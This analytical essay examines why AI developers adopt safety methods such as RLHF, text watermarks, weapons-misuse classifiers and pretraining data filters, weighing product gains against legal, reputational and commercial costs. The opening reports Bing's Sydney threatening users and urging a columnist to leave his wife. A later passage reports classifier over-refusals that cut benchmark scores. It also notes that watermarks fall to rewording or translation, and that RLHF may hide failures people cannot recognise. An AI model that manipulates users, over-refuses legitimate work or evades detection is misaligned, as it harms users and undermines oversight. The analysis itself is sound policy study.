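In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, known internally as Sydney, to its search engine Bing. Within days users were posting conversations in which it argued with them and threatened them. Fortune (2023) reported that in a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it told him it loved him and tried to convince him to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns.

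Habryka saw this as new evidence in the dispute. He thought Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF, supervised training on chat transcripts, and that the resulting product was "economically unviable". On this reading, a large company needed RLHF to make a chatbot it could sell. That is very close to the joint explanation, because Bing Chat was capable and lively, and its problem was its behavior.

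The reading depends on how Microsoft trained the model, and Habryka relied on a guess by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. Gwern proposed that OpenAI had given Microsoft an early model without its RLHF data or code, and that Microsoft, in a hurry to beat Google, had fine-tuned it on sample dialogues. Gwern's clues included the model's habit of repeating itself, which is common in base models and rare in ChatGPT. Willison shared some of these suspicions in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* but described the account as speculation.

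Later evidence confirms part of it:

- In March 2023 Microsoft announced that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4.
- In June the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against launching without further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*.
- On March 1 Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive who ran Bing, had listed "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" among the changes in an update. This shows that Microsoft was using RLHF by then, but not whether it had done so at launch.
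- Microsoft staff later described hundreds of workers comparing pairs of answers from the company's version of GPT-4. In their telling this came before the Bing launch, which contradicts Gwern unless they had the order wrong.

Microsoft released a strong model with too little training, but nobody outside the two companies knows whether it skipped RLHF or did it badly. A commenter on Christiano's essay objected that Bing Chat was much worse than good supervised training could achieve. Text-davinci-002 had no RLHF and didn't repeat itself the way Bing Chat did. Habryka accepted that poor data might be the cause, but offered to bet that more supervised training alone would still leave Microsoft with far worse failures than ChatGPT's.

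Bing Chat also differed from ChatGPT in ways unrelated to training. It read live search results, including articles about its own strange behavior, which could prompt it to repeat that behavior. Parakhin said that in long conversations Bing Chat lost track of who had said what and began predicting the user's next message instead of answering. It was also a stronger model, and *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, an early post collecting its failures, raised the possibility that such behavior is harder to remove from larger models. Schulman's recollections give this some support. He recalled that OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, made with all the techniques from its instruction-following work, occasionally gave amazing answers but sometimes produced "pretty unhinged outputs".

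"Economically unviable" is also too strong. Microsoft kept Bing Chat online and soon began relaxing the limits. When Parakhin polled his followers about conversation length, 94% of the 64 who voted wanted more turns, which gives little sign that the scandal had put them off. By June the new Bing was still far behind ChatGPT, which had 200 million monthly users by one firm's estimate, according to Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft’s AI Push*. But Bing had been far behind Google for more than a decade, so we can't infer much from its modest share about how badly the publicity hurt it.

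Even so, the episode shows why Christiano's evidence about average quality might not capture what companies care about. Parakhin said that most conversations lasted one to three turns and that his team had only recently discovered the drift in longer ones. The average conversation was fine, but Microsoft still had to restrict the whole product within days. One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* guessed that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does much more to prevent bad ones, which largely determine whether a company releases a product. If so, Christiano could be right about the modest gain in quality and Habryka right about the commercial obstacle. Another commenter pointed out that bad answers matter less to someone who generates five and keeps the best one.

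OpenAI's handling of GPT-4 is better evidence of its motives than anything it said about Bing. The model finished its initial training in August 2022, and Schulman remembers everyone being excited about it, but OpenAI didn't release it until March 2023. Seven months is a long time to hold back your best model when you are about to have serious rivals. Schulman thought it wasn't ready because it was unreliable, sometimes made a lot of things up and sometimes behaved wildly. The first two problems make a product less useful and the third makes it embarrassing, so the delay fits the joint explanation best, although a company that cared only about usefulness might also have waited.

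### What the companies wrote at the time

Developers' statements in their papers are less candid than a forum argument, but they date from when the decisions were being made. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in 2022 that an alignment technique with a high tax, meaning a large loss of performance on other tasks, "might not see adoption". They wanted a low tax so that developers of future, more capable systems would have no incentive to leave them unaligned. They thus gave a safety reason for keeping the tax low and the model useful. They evidently expected other developers to choose on performance, and they designed the method so that those developers would still adopt it.

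Bai and colleagues at Anthropic went further the same year. They found that RLHF barely reduced their large models' abilities, and concluded that there was "little reason to deploy" such models without alignment training. This argument is addressed to readers who may not care about alignment at all, and would be unnecessary if they already accepted harm reduction as a sufficient reason for the training.

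Meta adopted preference training later and was not part of the group that developed it, which makes its reasons especially useful. Touvron and colleagues wrote in the Llama 2 paper that fine-tuning on human preferences greatly improves both the "usability and safety" of commercial assistants, which could support any of the explanations. Their discussion of the results is more revealing, because it describes how the team's views changed. Many of them had at first preferred supervised training, because an example answer contains more information than a choice between two answers, and had regarded reinforcement learning as unstable. They changed their minds because reinforcement learning proved effective for the time and money it took.

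Touvron and colleagues also explain why they think RLHF worked. People who write example answers vary a lot in skill, and a model that imitates them learns from their bad answers as well as their good ones. Its quality can't rise much above that of the best writers. People agree more readily about which of two answers is better, so a reward model quickly learns to give the worst answers low scores. This explanation matches the commenter's guess that RLHF mainly removes bad answers. Meta's reason for choosing comparisons over imitation therefore applied to both helpfulness and safety.

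### Invented for one reason, adopted for another

Christiano built RLHF to make progress on controlling future AI, while Mistral later used preference training only to make a model follow instructions. These facts are compatible because the inventors' motives determined when the method became available and what its first versions looked like, but each company could then keep or drop it for its own reasons. If OpenAI had hired nobody who worried about advanced AI, companies might have adopted RLHF a few years later than they did, or settled for the repeated editing that Schulman described.

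This limits what Christiano's testimony can establish. It is excellent evidence of why he worked on RLHF and reasonable evidence of why OpenAI's early team did. But by January 2023 he had been gone from the company for two years, so his claim about revenue was an outsider's estimate, though a well-informed one. He later added a note guessing that his work from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, though not the top 10, and had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. This admission is more credible than a denial would have been because it is uncomfortable for a safety researcher to make.

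Company statements call for more skepticism, because a company benefits from describing product work as safety work. OpenAI presented InstructGPT as alignment research, and VentureBeat and Tech Brew both mentioned toxic language in their headlines, even though the model had improved far more at following instructions. Such coverage helps a company reassure worried customers and regulators, and recruit researchers who don't want to work on just a product. OpenAI's Schulman said more plainly that instruction following was the company's main reinforcement learning effort "because those were the models that were being deployed into production".

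Researchers inside a company have the opposite incentive. An alignment team that wants computing time and staff benefits from showing that its work improves the product, so a safety-minded author may stress usefulness more than they care about it. The papers by Ouyang and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues could both be read this way. If so, their commercial arguments are weak evidence of what the researchers themselves wanted, but decent evidence of what they thought would persuade the people who controlled the budget.

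## Safety methods that bring no product benefit

Preference training improved companies' products, but many safety methods don't. A hidden mark that identifies AI-written text may help a teacher or a newspaper editor, but not the person who asked for the text. If companies adopted preference training mainly because it improved their products, they need another reason to adopt methods like this one.

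### When a method is worth its cost

Suppose that a developer adopts a method when

P + L + V > C

P is the product gain, the extra revenue from customers who like the result. L is the legal and reputational loss that the method avoids. V is the amount the developer would pay for safety for its own sake. C is the cost, which includes computing, staff and lost revenue from any customers who leave. The table applies this condition to an imaginary company, using invented numbers in millions of dollars a year.

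| | Preference training | Method with no product gain | Same method, required by law | Same method, if rivals use it too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product gain (P) | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoided loss (L) | 30 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Value placed on safety (V) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Computing and staff (part of C) | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Customers who leave (part of C) | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Benefit minus cost | 195 | −15 | 25 | 5 |

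The product gain from preference training is five times its cost, so this company would adopt it even with no interest in safety and no fear of scandal. Without a product gain, L and V must cover the whole cost, and they fall $15 million short. The company would adopt the method anyway if it valued safety (V) at more than $20 million a year instead of $5 million. A law could also make up the difference, since a 10% chance of a $400 million fine adds $40 million to L. In the last column, customers can't avoid the method by switching to a rival, which removes two-thirds of the cost.

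No company can put an exact figure on V, and the terms affect one another. For example, a public promise turns some of V into L, because breaking the promise would embarrass the company.

Harmlessness data brings almost no product benefit, since helpfulness data alone makes a model useful and users dislike refusals. Companies adopted it anyway, probably in part because those that already had raters, software and a reward model for helpfulness could add a second set of comparisons fairly cheaply. Watermarks, misuse classifiers and data filters are separate systems, so companies can't reuse as much of that setup for them.

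### How a text watermark works

A language model often has several reasonable choices for the next word and picks one at random, weighted by probability. A watermark replaces the random numbers used for this pick with numbers computed from a secret key and the last few words. The choices still look random, but anyone with the key can check whether the words match it. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players would notice no difference, but someone who knew pi could later tell from the moves that the numbers came from it.

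Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind (*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, 2024). It chooses each word by a knockout tournament. The model draws candidates from its usual probabilities, and the key determines a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate in every round. In each round, candidates are paired, the one with the higher score advances, and ties are broken at random.

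Suppose that the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a 50% chance each, and that the tournament has one round between two candidates. If the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, "overcast" wins unless both candidates happen to be "grey", so its chance rises to 75%. After other words the scores may be reversed, so over many sentences each word still appears half the time. For a single round,

average score of the chosen word = 0.5 + 0.25 × (chance that the two candidates differ)

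In this example the average is 0.625, while text written without the key averages 0.5. If the model gives one word a 99% probability, the candidates differ only 2% of the time and the average is 0.505, which is almost impossible to tell from 0.5. The detector therefore needs a long text with many points where several words are likely, and it works poorly on code or mathematics. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds to get more evidence from each word. They also note that RLHF can narrow the range of words a model is likely to use, so preference training can make watermarking less effective.

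### Google's release and OpenAI's delay

Google's watermark takes very little computing to run. On a small open model, Dathathri and colleagues found that it raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, an increase of 0.57%. They also sent a random share of real queries to a watermarked version of Gemini and compared users' ratings across about 20 million responses. The watermarked version had slightly better thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, by 0.01% and 0.02% respectively, but neither difference was statistically significant. A study for the European Commission (2026) likewise found that marking text takes little computing and doesn't significantly lower its quality.

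Google put the watermark into Gemini in 2024, when no law yet required it. The EU had already passed its AI Act, so Google may have been preparing for a requirement it knew was coming. Google also runs a search engine and an email service, where recognizing its own models' text could be of some use, although Dathathri and colleagues don't give this as a reason.

OpenAI had a working watermark at about the same time but didn't release it. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that staff had discussed the project for about two years and the tool had been ready for about one. Willison (2024) quotes the Journal's account of two surveys OpenAI carried out in April 2023. People worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one. But 69% of ChatGPT users expected it to lead to false accusations, and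 nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

Google and OpenAI had measured different possible drawbacks of watermarking. Gemini's users were rating answers whose watermark they couldn't see, so Google's experiment shows that the text was no worse. OpenAI's users were thinking about getting caught or being falsely accused, and better text would not solve either problem. Some of that 30% would surely have stayed, whatever they told the survey. But if even a tenth of them had left, OpenAI would have lost 3% of its users, a much bigger drawback than half a percent of extra waiting time.

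OpenAI gave other reasons in public, in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It stated that people could easily defeat the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it. It also worried about stigmatizing people who use AI to write in a second language, and about the number of false positives in a very large volume of text. These are serious objections. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 100 of every 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves.

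### The EU's marking duty

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it. Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, mentions a very similar California law that took effect the same day. Anthropic announced its text watermark in August, and OpenAI announced one on October 5, roughly three years after its earlier tool was reportedly ready. Both companies gave the EU law as their reason, OpenAI in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026).

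OpenAI's 2024 objections still applied. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the new detector finds about 80% of marked 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token ones, on psychology texts and with a target false-positive rate of 1%. It does much worse on mathematics, and it finds only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. OpenAI limits the detector to approved researchers and expert organizations because of the risk of errors, which should prevent some false accusations. But the watermark is still easy to remove, so the law is the most plausible explanation for the policy change.

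The two companies also differ in where they apply the watermark. OpenAI is adding it to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for users in the EU, and is "not making text watermarking a global default at launch". API customers anywhere can turn it on, but it is off by default. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it by region.

Anthropic's announcement was a small test of OpenAI's old survey. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) shows how angry some writers were, and the headline of TechRadar's *'New models will mark AI-generated content from day one'* predicted that Claude would start "hemorrhaging customers". Some of the complaints were about quality, but Anthropic found no effect on it in internal tests. OpenAI also published similar benchmark scores with and without its own watermark,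 according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). A more substantial worry, reported in Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), is that text may carry a detectable mark even if Claude only proofread or translated it. Neither company has published figures on how many customers left.

OpenAI treated images differently, attaching signed information about their origin from 2024 and adding Google's invisible watermark in May 2026 (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). The company considered fake images and audio a higher risk than text. In the adoption condition, L is larger for images because a fake photograph can cause a scandal within hours. C is probably smaller too, since fewer people need to pass off generated pictures as their own work than generated essays or reports.

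### Classifiers against weapons-related misuse

Anthropic's misuse classifiers block conversations that appear to involve topics such as biological weapons. Ordinary customers gain nothing from them, and a few lose help they wanted for good reasons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of its classifiers increased computing by 23.7%. InstructGPT's fine-tuning took little computing and OpenAI did it only once, whereas a classifier requires extra computing for every conversation. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's website, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

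The next version checks all traffic with a test of the model's internal activity that needs very little computing, and runs a more demanding check only on exchanges that look suspicious. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that this takes a fortieth of the computing of a single classifier that reads every exchange, with a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. (The 23.7% figure is for an older design with separate classifiers for prompts and answers, so dividing it by 40 would not give the new figure.) In under a year and a half, Anthropic had greatly reduced both the extra computing and the refusals.

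Safeguards that burden users little on average can still heavily burden the few who work on sensitive subjects. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged that the model's safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would frustrate some users. When a classifier flags a request, the system may pass it to a weaker model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's measured accuracy on the science test GPQA Diamond from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th.

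On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks the safeguards sent to it, which brought the combined pass rate down to 22.0%. If the combined figure is a simple weighted average, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. This widened Fable 5's gap behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored about 24%, from about one point to two.

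In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests, with the biggest improvement for everyday questions about health and education.

Anthropic had introduced the classifiers to meet a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards before the company released a model that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had this ability, so it released the model with the classifiers in place.

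This kind of promise makes classifiers commercially valuable. If Anthropic were willing to release a model without classifiers, adding them would bring no product gain. Under the promise, it can't release the model without them, so they are worth as much to the company as all the revenue from the model. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 describes the safeguards in these terms, as having become "robust enough for a general release". The promise has this effect only as long as the company would really hold the model back, which depends on V and on how much breaking the promise would hurt its reputation.

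### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer can also remove dangerous material from a model's training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological weapons. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Later training on the missing material largely failed to add the knowledge to the filtered models, but they could still use such information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

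Anthropic described a similar experiment in August 2025. Filtering lowered a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, again without a noticeable loss in other abilities. Guessing would score 25%, so the drop, though only 2.9 points, removed a third of the model's lead over chance.

OpenAI has used the method in products. Its 2024 system card for GPT-4o lists weapons-related information among the material OpenAI filtered out of the pretraining data. In August 2025, OpenAI reused those filters for gpt-oss, a pair of models with downloadable weights. Filtering makes particular sense for such models because their developer can't add a classifier or withdraw them after release, as Mistral found with Mistral 7B. Few other developers describe their pretraining data in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether they do the same.

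A filter may remove exactly the knowledge that a vaccine researcher wants, and tests of unrelated abilities wouldn't reveal the loss. Mistakes are also hard to correct, because a developer who filters too much may have to repeat part of the pretraining. But ordinary customers have little reason to notice the filter or to leave because of it. With C this low, a modest concern about safety or scandal is enough for a developer to adopt filtering, and OpenAI did so voluntarily while it was holding back its watermark.

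### The ban on nudification apps

"Nudification" apps turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. These images are both the product and the harm, so a developer that prevents the harm loses all its revenue. A few companies may refuse to offer the feature on principle, but the rest will sell it unless L is very large.

The EU has tried to make it large by law. *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), a European Commission announcement, reports that the ban took effect on December 2 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers added the ban to the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July, half a year after the scandal over Grok's altered photographs. X had already restricted Grok's image tools by then, which shows that a large company with a reputation to protect can respond to a scandal before a specific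 ban exists. Anonymous apps with no reputation to lose are a better test of the law, and it is too early to know how many will comply.

Lawmakers can also take an incentive away. The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives companies that were about to pay for compliance a reason to wait.

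### The case for a negative alignment tax

In 2024 researchers at AE Studio, a software company that also works on alignment, argued that leading laboratories had adopted RLHF because they couldn't compete without it, and probably not because they feared a catastrophe. They concluded that alignment researchers should look for more methods with a negative tax, meaning methods that improve a model's performance as well as its safety, because even a company that cared only about profit would have to use them. Their candidates included rewarding a model for each correct step of its reasoning instead of only for the final answer, and designing systems whose own goals include other people's interests.

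Their account of RLHF fits the years after ChatGPT better than it fits OpenAI's first use of the method, when Christiano thought it barely affected revenue. A more important objection came from a critic who argued that if developers told raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harmlessness, the model would lose no capability and might gain some. The benefit would then come from the helpfulness training, and the harmlessness training would still reduce capability. Anthropic's experiments with separate helpfulness and harmlessness data largely support this, although its large models lost little when trained on both.

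Other critics objected to how the costs and benefits of safety methods were counted. If nine out of ten safety methods improve the product enough to justify their cost, a company still has to be persuaded to adopt the tenth, and worries about an alignment tax are about that one. A method that improves a model may also cost more than another way to get the same improvement, in which case choosing the safer method is still a sacrifice. And even if alignment research usually makes AI more useful, a dangerous system could remain easier to build than a safe one.

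The most serious criticism is that RLHF may hide failures. It teaches a model to avoid actions that people can recognize as bad, so good behavior in training is poor evidence about harm that people can't recognize. Another objection, which Christiano had faced, is that RLHF makes AI more profitable. The AE Studio researchers replied that companies were racing ahead anyway, and that models that readily explained how to make weapons would be dangerous too. They agreed that RLHF was far from a complete solution and warned against presenting ordinary capability gains as safety work.

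The negative-tax strategy works poorly for watermarks, classifiers and data filters. None of them makes a model better at what its users want, and more research seems unlikely to change that, because the benefits go to other people. But research has made the tax smaller. Anthropic's second classifier system takes far less computing than its predecessors, and Google designed a watermark that raters couldn't notice. A method doesn't need a negative tax if L and V outweigh the tax it imposes, so researchers who want companies to adopt their work may do better to aim for a very small tax than for a product benefit.

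### Reliability as a selling point

Some people expect the market to supply more of the incentive for safety work as AI agents begin to act alone. A user who asks a chatbot for a recipe can ignore a bad answer, but a company whose agent pays invoices may not discover a mistake until the money is gone. Customers would pay more for an agent that follows instructions, admits uncertainty and doesn't cheat on its tasks. This extends Kahn's argument about business buyers, and it is plausible for failures that hurt the customer.

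Companies that want reliable agents don't gain a reason to use the methods above. Watermarking an agent's text or keeping information about pathogens out of its training doesn't make it more reliable for its owner. A classifier can make it less reliable by passing part of a long task to a weaker model. Companies also don't need to prevent harm that customers want in order to make a product reliable. Nudification apps, for example, presumably do what their users ask.

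Like the InstructGPT raters, buyers will seldom see failures that are rare or well hidden. If two agents look equally reliable in a month's trial, buyers will choose between them on price and ability, so a company that spent money preventing rare failures gets nothing back unless someone can measure the difference. Good public tests would help, and so would insurers who charge more to cover agents that fail those tests.

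### Law, liability and shared commitments

Developers have adopted some costly methods voluntarily, so the more pessimistic view that such methods will spread only through regulation, liability or commitments that rivals share is too strong. Google watermarked Gemini's text two years before the law required it, Anthropic introduced its classifiers under its own policy, and OpenAI filtered its pretraining data without any rival having agreed to do so. OpenAI's text watermark does support the pessimistic view, because the company had the technology and knew that the public approved of it, but released the watermark only when the law required one.

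In these voluntary cases, the burden was mostly extra computing or fell on a small group of users. The watermark was a harder decision for OpenAI because it expected many customers to leave for a rival. Shared rules can fix that problem, though engineering can't. The survey asked users what they would do if a rival had no watermark, so the risk of losing them is much smaller when the main rivals have one too. Around 190 organizations have signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content, according to Anthropic, and Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that agreed to the rules.

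Dathathri and colleagues point out that watermarks are difficult to enforce on open models, which people run on their own computers. A student determined to cheat can use one of these models to get around the rules. The code also supports a legal duty, so we can learn little from it about how well a purely voluntary agreement would hold.

None of the cases tests liability, which would make companies pay for harm after it happens. Liability should work best when the victim can show which company's model was involved. For text, a watermark would supply that evidence, so a company that expects lawsuits has another reason not to add one voluntarily. Liability is also a weak deterrent against the worst misuse of biology, since the damage could exceed what any company could pay.

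Shared commitments can also include exceptions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that companies which had signed a separate EU code, on general-purpose models, discussed "marginal-risk" clauses with the Commission's AI Office in July 2026. Such a clause would let a company consider deploying an unsafe model if competitors had begun deploying theirs, on the reasoning that its own restraint would then prevent little additional harm. The AI Office answered that companies could use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards. If the clauses became routine, one careless competitor could release every other company from its commitments, and classifiers like Anthropic's would again burden their developer without improving its product.
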